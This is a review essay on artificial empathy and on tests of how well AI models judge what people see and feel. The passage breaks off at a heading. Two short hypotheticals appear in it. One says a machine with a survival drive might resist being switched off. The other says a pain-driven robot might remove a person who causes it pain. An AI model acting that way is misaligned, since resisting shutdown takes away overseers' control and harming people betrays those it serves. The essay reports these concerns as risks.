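The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man proposed in 2019 that machines should have bodies they need to keep within safe limits, so that events could matter to them. This has grown into a research programme on artificial empathy. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, who include Damasio, argue that care for others can grow out of an agent's own vulnerability and mortality. They report no new experiment. Their argument has roughly four steps:

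1. An agent whose body can fail has to keep away from states it can't recover from.
2. The best way to do this in an unpredictable world is to keep as many future options open as possible. The technical term is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next.
3. Other agents can open up options or close them off, so it often pays to keep them in working order.
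4. An agent that can't fully control its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, and may come to treat reliable companions as part of itself.

In the simplest case, an agent with four actions that lead to four different states has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A dead agent has none, because every action leaves it in the same state.

In the third step, an agent's help depends on the other agent being useful to it. But a robot in a care home, one of the settings Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, would look after people who can do little to widen its options. The fourth step could cover them, but it is the most speculative part of the argument. If agents include others for their reliability, they would also be unlikely to include a frail and unpredictable patient.

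Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's work as support. But the agents in those experiments were vulnerable in every condition, and helped only when the designers added their partner's drive to their own. In the open field, uncoupled agents didn't learn to help even though each might later need its partner to rescue it. A defender could reply that the agents were not really mortal, since the simulation restarted after each death, and that they were trained to reduce a drive rather than to keep their options open. That is fair, but the claim still lacks a direct test. Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention simulated agents that gave up some freedom of movement to let a pet move more. Those agents were trying to increase the variety of a set of states that included the pet's, which looks like another form of coupling.

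They accept that a machine with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, but think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

### What robots have done

Real robots have so far done much less than the simulated agents. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews three decades of work, most of it on how robots express emotion. The early robot Kismet responded to people with suitable postures, tones of voice and facial expressions. Leonardo learned from a person's tone of voice that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good.

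Lim has proposed that a low battery could serve as a robot's hunger, and hot motors as its feeling of being too hot. A robot vacuum cleaner already regulates itself by returning to its charger, though few people would say that it feels hungry. In 2015, Lim and her colleague Hiroshi Okuno went further with a basic robot that connected such physical states to the voices of human caregivers, who praised, scolded or comforted it, or tried to get its attention. A part of its software modelled on the insula linked what happened around the robot to whether its body was doing well or badly.

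The survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes a humanoid robot that Feng and colleagues built with a pain signal. Its network learned to predict the robot's sensor readings when it was undamaged. An injury caused prediction errors, which switched on the pain signal. The robot also learned to associate certain sights with earlier injuries, so the signal could come on before any damage occurred. However, the signal concerned the robot's own body, and the survey doesn't describe it responding to anyone else's injury.

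A robot can also protect others without such a signal. Bussmann and colleagues mention a wheeled robot, built by Alan Winfield and his colleagues in 2014, that could intervene to keep a second robot, which represented a person, from coming to harm. It used an internal model to predict what was about to happen.

Lim and Yalçin doubt whether anyone should build robots with real feelings, partly because the robots might suffer. They also worry that a robot driven to reduce its own pain might try to remove the source, which could be the person who wanted its sympathy. In a milder case, if a clumsy cook kept setting off the kitchen robot's damage signal, the robot could either buy the cook oven gloves or keep the cook out of the kitchen.

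Their review describes no experiment that gave a robot such a signal, asked it to judge what people were feeling, and compared its answers with the people's own reports. If it also tested an identical robot without the signal, such an experiment could show whether a feeling-like objective helps a machine understand people at all.

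## Tests of how well machines estimate what people see, sense and feel

Researchers have already run many tests of how well machines with no pain signal judge what people perceive and feel. These machines' scores are the baseline that a robot with a feeling-like objective would have to beat. The meaning of a score depends on where the correct answer comes from. Geometry determines whether a person can see a mug. Experiments with many people have measured how similar two colours or two notes seem. Nobody can measure a feeling from outside in the same way, so researchers rely on the person's own report or on observers' opinions.

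### Whether a person can see something, and how it looks to them

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether somebody can see an object, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. If a robot sees a 6 on a card lying on a table, a person sitting opposite can see the card too (Level 1), but the 6 looks like a 9 to them (Level 2). Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, explain that children learn Level 1 before Level 2. Adults make Level 1 judgements quickly, but their Level 2 judgements take longer the more the other person's viewpoint differs from their own.

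For Level 1, the robot can imagine a straight line from the person's eyes to the object. The person can see the object if the line lies within their field of view and nothing opaque crosses it. For Level 2, the robot has to turn the whole scene. Suppose that, from where the robot stands, an object is a distance *x* to the right of the person and *y* beyond them, and that the person faces an angle α clockwise from the robot's own direction. The object's distance to the person's right is then:

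*x* · cos α − *y* · sin α

If both face the same way, the answer is *x*. If they face each other, α is 180° and the answer is −*x*, so left and right are reversed. At 90° the answer is −*y*, which depends only on how near the object is to the robot. A machine that has only learned to swap left and right will be correct at 180° but often wrong at angles between 0° and 180°.

Prunty and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The models were shown a room from above, with a figure, some symbols on the floor, and an arrow showing which way the figure faced. One model, o3, was 75 to 79% accurate at every angle when judging whether the figure could see a symbol. It was also given a harder task, judging what a symbol on the figure's left or right looked like to the figure. It scored 77% when its viewpoint and the figure's were within 45° of each other, but only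 27% when they were 90 to 135° apart. On simpler Level 2 questions, o3 and another reasoning model did best when the viewpoints were nearly the same or nearly opposite. Prunty and colleagues tested no people, but earlier research found that adults do the original task very accurately.

An older study, *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), tested both people and AI models on whether a green camera in a realistic scene had a clear view of a red ball. Twenty people were right 86.8% of the time, while GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 scored between 50 and 52%, no better than guessing. Those models are long out of date, but another result still matters. After training on thousands of examples, many image-recognition networks came close to the human score. The researchers then moved the camera and ball step by step, so that an object came between them and later left the view clear. The networks'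 accuracy dropped to chance because they had learned to rely on the size and position of the camera and ball in the picture instead of the line between them. People still scored 87% on this test, though only three took it.

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a Level 2 test to 103 publicly available models. Each model saw a card with characters on it and had to choose what a toy monkey on the far side would see. The models averaged 9.0%, where guessing would give 25%, and 76% of their answers repeated the camera's view. However, the answer key seems to be wrong. The card stands upright with the monkey facing its back, but the key shows the characters rotated 180 degrees, so that "d" becomes "p", which is how a card lying flat would look from across a table. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see blank paper, or a mirror-image "b"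 if the ink showed through. The models did tend to repeat the camera's view, but the 9.0% isn't a fair measure of their accuracy.

Wang and colleagues ran control tests on 24 of the models. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from their own 90.4% of the time, but rotated the characters correctly only 26.1% of the time, even when the question didn't involve the monkey's view. Their main difficulty therefore seems to be rotating the image, rather than recognising that others see things differently. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites another study, of 43 models, that found a strong bias towards the model's own view, while humans were 91% accurate.

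A machine must also estimate where the person is looking. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) identifies an error that would mislead a machine watching a cook who faces the sink while glancing sideways at a mug. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) found that models could correctly detect which way a figure faced and still fail to take its perspective. One possible remedy is to give models this information in a more usable form, such as the inputs described in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026), which encode the positions of a figure's body parts and the direction it faces.

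### Acting on what another person sees

A robot that knows what someone can see may still fetch the wrong object when that person asks for something. Psychologists study this kind of error in people with the Director Task, in which a director asks a participant to move objects, some of which only the participant can see. If the director asks for "the largest block" and the largest one is hidden from them, they must mean the largest block they can see, but adults often reach for the hidden one.

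Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave a version of the task to nine models from six companies. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time but moved the correct block only 12.0% of the time, a gap of 59 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used published experiments to estimate a comparable gap of about 44 points for adults and between 59 and 72 points for children and adolescents. These comparisons are rough because the human experiments used different versions of the task and the models saw only 12 scenes. The 12.0% figure is also an average of very different scores, since seven of the nine models never moved the correct block and Gemini 3.0 Pro always did.

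Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, found that the test itself can produce such a gap, which looks like evidence that models know what others see but can't use the knowledge. They showed models 160 scenes and asked which block the model would move when the director said "move the largest block". In half of the comparison, they first asked which blocks the director could see. They also tested adding a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so can't be referring to them. The table shows how often some of the models chose the hidden block.

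| Model | Request only | Asked first what the director sees | Asked first, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |

Most models made more errors after answering a question about the director's view, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. Guo and colleagues think that answering it led the models to interpret the next request as being about their own view. Qwen's written reasoning fits this explanation, since it relied on the largest block in the model's own view in 39% of cases with the question and 12% without it. Rewording the request as "Which number does the director want you to move?" also reduced errors in the six GPT models that showed the effect.

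In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, asking about the director's view had the opposite effect and raised correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. The two experiments differ in their labels, scenes and wording, and nobody knows which difference matters. So neither experiment gives a single figure for how well models take another's perspective. GPT-6 Astra rarely made the error, choosing the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies even after the question. Guo and colleagues tested no people, so it isn't known whether the question would have misled people too.

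### Robots that take account of a person's view

A robot could avoid estimating someone's view by receiving it directly. *HEIR* (2026) describes a robot that can use a person's own view and gaze. Without them, the robot made mistakes because its camera and the spoken request didn't give it enough information. When somebody asked for the bottle of water on the desk, it went to another bottle on a nearer coffee table. When somebody said "bring me that thing" in front of a table with a bottle and a glasses case, it picked up the wrong one. Knowing where the person was looking let it identify the right object. The researchers observed these as individual cases and gave no accuracy score.

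Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, instead had robots infer a person's field of view from what the person did. If θ is the angle the person can see, the robot updates its belief *b* after each action:

*b*ₜ(θ) ∝ P(action | history, θ) · *b*ₜ₋₁(θ)

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the cook's field of view is 30° or 90°, and the cook walks past an onion they need, which lies 40° to one side. The cook could see it only with the wider view. If the probability of walking past the onion is 0.2 with the wider view and 0.9 with the narrower one, the probability of the narrower view rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. A robot that didn't account for the limits of people's sight might conclude that the cook didn't want an onion.

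Fu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people in two computer games, using a mask to limit what each person could see. In a cooking game, players completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that tried to stay in view and 3.17 with the ordinary version. In a driving game, players had 1.17 collisions per session when the other cars stayed out of view and 1.42 when the cars moved into view. A robot that can estimate what a person sees therefore still needs a way to determine whether being in view would help.

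The results don't show how accurately the robot estimated each player's field of view. The researchers knew the true angle, because the mask set it at either 30° or 60°, but they report the teams' performance instead. A robot that always moved in front of the cook might have helped nearly as much without estimating the angle.

### How similar two sensations seem

A robot can use geometry to work out that someone sees an orange mug, but not that orange looks more like red than like green. Facts of this kind come from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. A common method is to present people with many pairs of stimuli and ask how similar the two in each pair seem.

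In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT models written questions about the senses. They described colours by the codes that web designers use, for example, and asked the models to rate how similar each pair was. They also tested pitch, loudness, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six areas.

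The ratings also reproduced patterns that a simple physical measure would miss. The B above middle C is closer in frequency to middle C than the next C up. But people hear notes an octave apart as alike, so a diagram of their judgements forms a spiral, with each C above the last. The models' ratings produced this spiral too, along with the colour wheel. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name colours in English and Russian, its answers also varied with language as people's do.

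*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense, including sensations from inside the body. The larger models' ratings were broadly like people's, but GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and internal sensations. The mismatch on internal sensations is worrying because they matter most for judging hunger or pain.

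Overlap with training data is a particular problem for these tests. Textbooks have described the colour circle and the octave for decades, and a model could repeat their accounts of human judgements without inferring anything from how people talk. This may hardly matter for a robot, since a correct fact is useful whatever its source. But it weakens the claim that ordinary language contains all this information, because some of what the model learned may come from reports of the same experiments that supply the right answers.

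### Matching colours without their names

A correlation can also overstate how alike two sets of judgements are. A researcher who compares a person's rating for red and orange with the model's rating for the same pair is assuming that the model's red corresponds to the person's red. A model could get a high correlation by separating reds from greens correctly while confusing different reds. Kawakita and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They removed the colour names from both sets of judgements and checked whether a computer could match the colours from their similarities alone.

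To see how the matching works, suppose people judge red and orange to be 1 unit apart, orange and green to be 3 apart, and red and green to be 4 apart. A model has three unnamed colours, A, B and C. A and B are 3.1 apart, B and C are 0.9 apart, and A and C are 4.2 apart. If A is green, B is orange and C is red, the two sets of distances differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.06. Swapping the labels on B and C gives a total of 2.26, so the first matching is much better.

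With more colours, the computer looks for the matching *T* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² · *T*ᵢₖ · *T*ⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* for people, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* for the model, and *T*ᵢₖ is how much of *i* the computer matches with *k*. The sum covers every combination of pairs. The method is called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, because it treats matching as moving a quantity of material from one set of points to the other. *T* can split a colour between several others, which makes the search easier. The researchers then put the names back and count how many colours the computer matched correctly.

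Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which can be matched one-to-one in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways. They found that GPT-4's judgements of colour similarity aligned very well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well. Two standard ways of representing colour as numbers couldn't be aligned with people's judgements, even though both correlated reasonably well with those judgements.

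A good match requires some asymmetry in how the colours are spaced. If they were spaced evenly round a perfect circle, the computer could rotate the whole circle without changing any distance, so it couldn't distinguish red from blue. The match with GPT-4 therefore shows that people's colour judgements are asymmetric enough for the colours to be told apart. It doesn't answer the inverted-spectrum argument, which concerns what seeing each colour is like rather than where the colour lies among the others.

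### Why these models need no feeling-like objective

These language models have nothing that functions as hunger or pain. Their designers trained them to predict text, and usually also to give answers that people rate highly. The models can still estimate how similar people find different sights, sounds and tastes, because people's descriptions of what they sense contain much of this information. People born blind can also learn about colour from other people's descriptions. Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much language reveals about perception, because a better model might extract more.

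So a machine can learn how sensations relate to one another without a feeling-like objective. But these tests leave out much of what the kitchen robot has to do, because researchers tell the model exactly which colours to compare. The robot has to work out what reached the person's senses. Even if it can predict how badly a mug at 80°C usually burns, it still has to determine how hot this mug was and whether the person let go in time.

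The six areas did not include pain or hunger. A feeling-like objective might be more useful for states that people rarely describe, such as the pleasant touch that some patients could neither feel nor judge in others. If a robot with a signal for pleasant touch judged it in others better than a language model did, that would be good evidence that the signal helped.

### Estimates checked against the person's own feelings

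Many systems for recognising emotion start with the face. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for this approach in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how reliably an emotion produces a particular expression, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the link holds across situations and cultures. They found that people sometimes scowl when angry or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache.

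Bayes' rule shows why this makes a scowl weak evidence. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time otherwise, and one person in ten is angry. A scowl then raises the probability of anger from 0.1 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 0.25, so someone who scowls is still probably not angry.

Professional actors' expressions vary too, although the actors are trying to be understood. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers judged the photographs differently when they read the scenarios. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, add that people express emotion with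 their whole bodies, and that a moving face conveys information that a photograph leaves out.

Faces provide some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to clips, and their own reports of what they felt. A neural network found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between different experiences. This is better evidence than a test with posed faces, because the right answer comes from the people who had the feelings. But a link between expressions and feelings across thousands of recordings may be too weak to identify what one person feels, and people watching clips know a camera is recording them.

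For pain, researchers often have both a self-report and a score calculated from the face. A widely used collection of videos, the UNBC-McMaster archive, shows patients with shoulder pain moving their arms. Trained coders rated the movement of individual facial muscles in each frame and combined the ratings into a pain score:

score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening) + (nose wrinkling or lip raising) + eye closure

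Where the formula offers a choice between movements, the coders use the stronger one. Eye closure scores 0 or 1 and the other three components score from 0 to 5, so the maximum is 16. A patient with a brow score of 3, an eyelid score of 2, a nose score of 1 and closed eyes would score 7. A patient in severe pain who kept a straight face would score 0, so a program can predict this score perfectly and still miss a great deal of pain. To test whether the program estimates pain, researchers would have to compare its output with the patients' own ratings, which the archive also contains.

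Experimenters can sometimes avoid relying on reports by causing the pain themselves. In 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed people with an arm in ice water, and the same people faking pain with an arm in warm water. People who watched the videos couldn't tell real pain from fake, and were right only 55% of the time after training. A computer that analysed the facial movements was right 85% of the time, so a machine can detect something in faces that people overlook. But the computer only had to choose between real and fake pain, which is much easier than judging how bad pain is.

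### Estimates checked against what other people think

Most tests of emotion recognition don't use people's own reports of what they felt. In RAVDESS, a commonly used set of voice recordings, 24 actors spoke the same two sentences in different emotional tones, and each recording is labelled with the emotion the actor was told to express. For GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments, paid readers chose the labels without knowing what the writers had felt. A program that matches these labels has learned how emotions sound when actors perform them, or what emotion a stranger would read into a comment.

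Context may provide better evidence than a face or a voice. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan and colleagues modelled how observers predict the feelings of contestants in a television game. Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model works in three steps:

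1. It infers from a player's choice what the player wanted and expected, including how much they cared about fairness and their reputation.
2. It compares the result with those wants and expectations. Psychologists call such comparisons appraisals.
3. It converts the appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, such as joy, relief, guilt and envy, using weights learned from people's answers.

A player's expected and actual winnings aren't enough to predict these emotions. Suppose the pot is $10,000 and each player thinks the other will split with probability 0.7. A player who splits expects $3,500 on average, and one who steals expects $7,000. If the other player steals, the player gets nothing either way. Stealing then leaves the larger gap between expected and actual winnings, but most people would expect a player who split to be angrier and one who stole to be more embarrassed. Houlihan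 and colleagues found that a version of the model with only monetary preferences couldn't explain observers' predictions.

The model follows the theory-theory approach: it infers feelings from a theory of how minds work and needs no feelings of its own. Its predictions closely matched those of observers but, as with Baker and colleagues' model of the hungry student, this shows only that it reasons much as observers do. The study didn't compare the predictions with what the contestants said they felt.

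Language models do well on tests of emotional understanding. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues compared three models with 567 people on short stories about events, goals and feelings in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024). The models agreed with people's typical answers at least as well as people agreed with one another. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. The answers to such tests come from experts, psychological theory or majority opinion, so even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with those sources.

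The nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Director Task did less well with moving shapes. They described frames from short films in which one triangle seems to coax, mock or trick another. Other models then scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. The average was 2.3, compared with a published average of 4.3 for typical adults. Triangles have no intentions, so the correct answer is only what the film-makers meant and most viewers see. The models may have lost information because they saw 16 still frames instead of a film.

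A machine could combine these sources of evidence. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, include reasoning from several cues among the abilities that a full account of emotion inference has to explain. If the face and the situation provide independent evidence about an emotion *e*, the calculation is:

P(*e* | face, situation) ∝ P(*e* | face) · P(*e* | situation) / P(*e*)

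In the earlier example, a scowl raised the probability of anger from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds. If the robot also knows that somebody has just insulted the person, and the insult alone would make anger 50% likely, the scowl raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The same scowl from somebody threading a needle would probably be very weak evidence of anger.

### Typical people and particular people

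Gandhi and colleagues found that in some cases a model predicted the most common human answer better than the average person did. Predicting the common answer helps in a test scored by consensus, but it can be a disadvantage when estimating one person's pain. Suppose the average pain rating varies across injuries with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and ratings from people with the same injury vary with a standard deviation of 2. If a machine predicted the average for each injury exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with those averages, but only 1.5 / √(1.5² + 2²), or 0.6, with individual people's ratings.

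The colour experiments have the same limitation. GPT-4's judgements matched those of people with typical colour vision, so its default answers would mislead a robot helping someone who can't tell red from green. The robot could do better if the person told it about their colour vision, or if it noticed that they left ripe tomatoes on the plant. A fair test would therefore check whether a machine's estimates predict how an individual differs from the average, especially after it has spent some time with them.

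What counts as typical also depends on who took part. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. It suggests that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean. A system trained on labels from one country may therefore interpret faces as people there do, and more data from the same country won't correct this.

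### Decoding from the brain

Researchers can use brain scanners to study individuals without relying on their faces or words. In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues scanned two people while each looked at 1,750 photographs, and built a model of how each person's visual cortex responded. They then showed each person 120 new photographs and used the model to identify which one the person was viewing from brain activity alone. The model was right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

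This method estimates a perceptual state very directly, but it uses data that a household robot won't have. The two people had to lie still in a scanner for hours, and the computer chose from a known set of 120 photographs. Decoding pain is harder to check, because there is no photograph to compare the result with. Researchers needed people's own pain ratings to find the brain pattern for felt pain that Krishnan and colleagues used.

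## Whether language models represent mental states or only predict responses

A language model that correctly says how someone feels may have estimated the person's state, or it may have learned which words usually follow such a description. Its answer would look the same either way. The strongest example of pure prediction so far is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its developers trained it only to predict participants' responses, without labels for what they were thinking or feeling.

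### Centaur's record

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe in *Centaur* how they built the model from Llama 3.1 70B, a publicly available language model from Meta. They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. In one experiment, participants learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. The transcript gives the rules, then lists each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed. The researchers then added new parameters to Llama, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and adjusted only those to predict the key presses.

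They measured success by the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. A lower score is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
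| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

These averages mean that, for new participants, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The second test took a game that Centaur had seen as a story about spaceships and changed the story to one about magic carpets.

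Centaur's win over the specialised model in the third test proves little, because that model was barely better than guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. The test also resembled games in Psych-101, though those had more than three options. The comparison with Llama is more informative, and it still favours Centaur.

Binz and colleagues also looked for signs that Centaur had learned more than which keys people were likely to press. People usually take longer over a choice when they are unsure, and Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted their response times better than the other models' did. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data. The people in the scanner were playing the spaceship game with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one, and neither version was in Centaur's training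 data. This shows that Centaur's internal activity contains information related to people's brain activity during the game. But a win or a loss affects both the player's brain and any model that receives the game's events as input, so their activity can correlate even if they work differently.

### Whether Centaur uses the right information

If Centaur worked out what participants were trying to do, it should do badly when it can't tell what the task is. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the specialised models.

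Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- **No instructions.** Centaur saw only the record of what happened on each turn. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** The rules now told the reader always to answer J. Centaur mostly carried on predicting what people had really done, and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
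- **Nothing but the choices.** Centaur saw a bare sequence of key presses, with no rules, trees or points. It beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

The last result is the most damaging. People's choices follow patterns unrelated to any particular task, such as a tendency to press the same key again. Suppose participants repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that uses only this fact, without any information about whether the participant was planting trees or flying a spaceship, would score −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50, which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56.

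The misleading instructions are a weaker test, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant, and the record showed that the participant didn't always press J. A sensible human observer would conclude that the participant was ignoring the rule. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of Liu and Ding's changes, so it does use information about the task. Liu and Ding accept this and say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

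Researchers can also test Centaur by having it take part in an experiment, where it sees only its own earlier choices and can't rely on those of a real participant. Binz and colleagues did this with three tasks and found that Centaur behaved much like people, including in how it explored unfamiliar options in a gambling game called the horizon task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, reports that in some runs Centaur never changed its choices after the better option became the worse one. It also failed to reproduce the main effect in the horizon task, where people explore differently depending on how many turns remain. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it kept following old rules more than people do, and a specialised model predicted people better. Critics cited by Science (2025) add that Centaur can recall far more digits than any person and report reaction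 times that no person could achieve.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) helps make sense of these failures by arguing that Centaur performs only one task, continuing a story about another agent in an experiment. On this view, Centaur is an observer of participants rather than a model of one. That would make it more relevant to empathy, because an empathetic machine also has to observe people. But this view leaves open whether Centaur predicts the next key press by representing the participant's mental states.

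Binz and colleagues best answer the charge that prediction explains nothing with a case study in which they used Centaur to improve a theory. They used a second language model to generate an explanation of how people choose between two products with several expert ratings. Its output was a rule that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that mixed the two strategies fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read it. Centaur helped identify the choices a theory ought to explain, but people had to supply the explanation. Binz and colleagues describe a unified theory of the mind as the next step.

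*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring that a model and people share a mechanism because their behaviour matches, since regularities in the dataset may explain much of the model's success. The objection is sound. Liu and Ding's results show that Centaur could get many of its good scores without estimating people's states, though they don't show that it makes no such estimate.

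### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Researchers asked language models direct questions about mental states before Centaur existed. In the classic false-belief test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In 2023 and 2024, Michal Kosinski, James Strachan and others reported that GPT-4 did well on such tests, sometimes as well as people. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to the tests could make earlier models fail. In one of his examples, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that someone looking at it would expect chocolate.

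Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones rarely have trouble with simple questions about who knows what. Researchers have become more interested in whether a model uses the answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions, each with two possible answers:

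1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because nobody can see into a closed can.
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay.
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

The story never mentions what Mary sees or believes, so the model has to infer that the can is opaque. Language models generated the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

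| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 got the awareness question right in almost every story but the behaviour question in fewer than two thirds. A model that predicted behaviour from its estimate of Mary's mental state couldn't produce scores like these. Suppose it estimates a 98% chance that Mary is unaware, and that 95% of unaware shoppers pay but only 5% of aware ones do. The chance that she pays is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 93%, so the model should choose "pay" nearly every time it judges her unaware.

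Some scores are far below 50%, so the models weren't guessing. They seem to have based their answers on what they had read about the mould rather than on what Mary knew. One of GPT-4o's explanations shows how this happens. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control. The explanation didn't account for the fact that the neighbour could see only the toolbox.

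The judgement question may make the problem look worse than it is, because "reasonable" is ambiguous. Buying mouldy food turns out badly whatever the buyer knew, so a model might have been judging the result rather than the buyer's decision. But the gap is still wide on the behaviour question, which doesn't have this ambiguity.

Gu and colleagues found that reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness raised its score from 67.0 to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1% on judgement. General advice to think step by step raised the scores only to 77.2% and 39.4%. So the model could use the information once it was in the text, but often failed to retrieve it without the reminder.

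### How general the gap is

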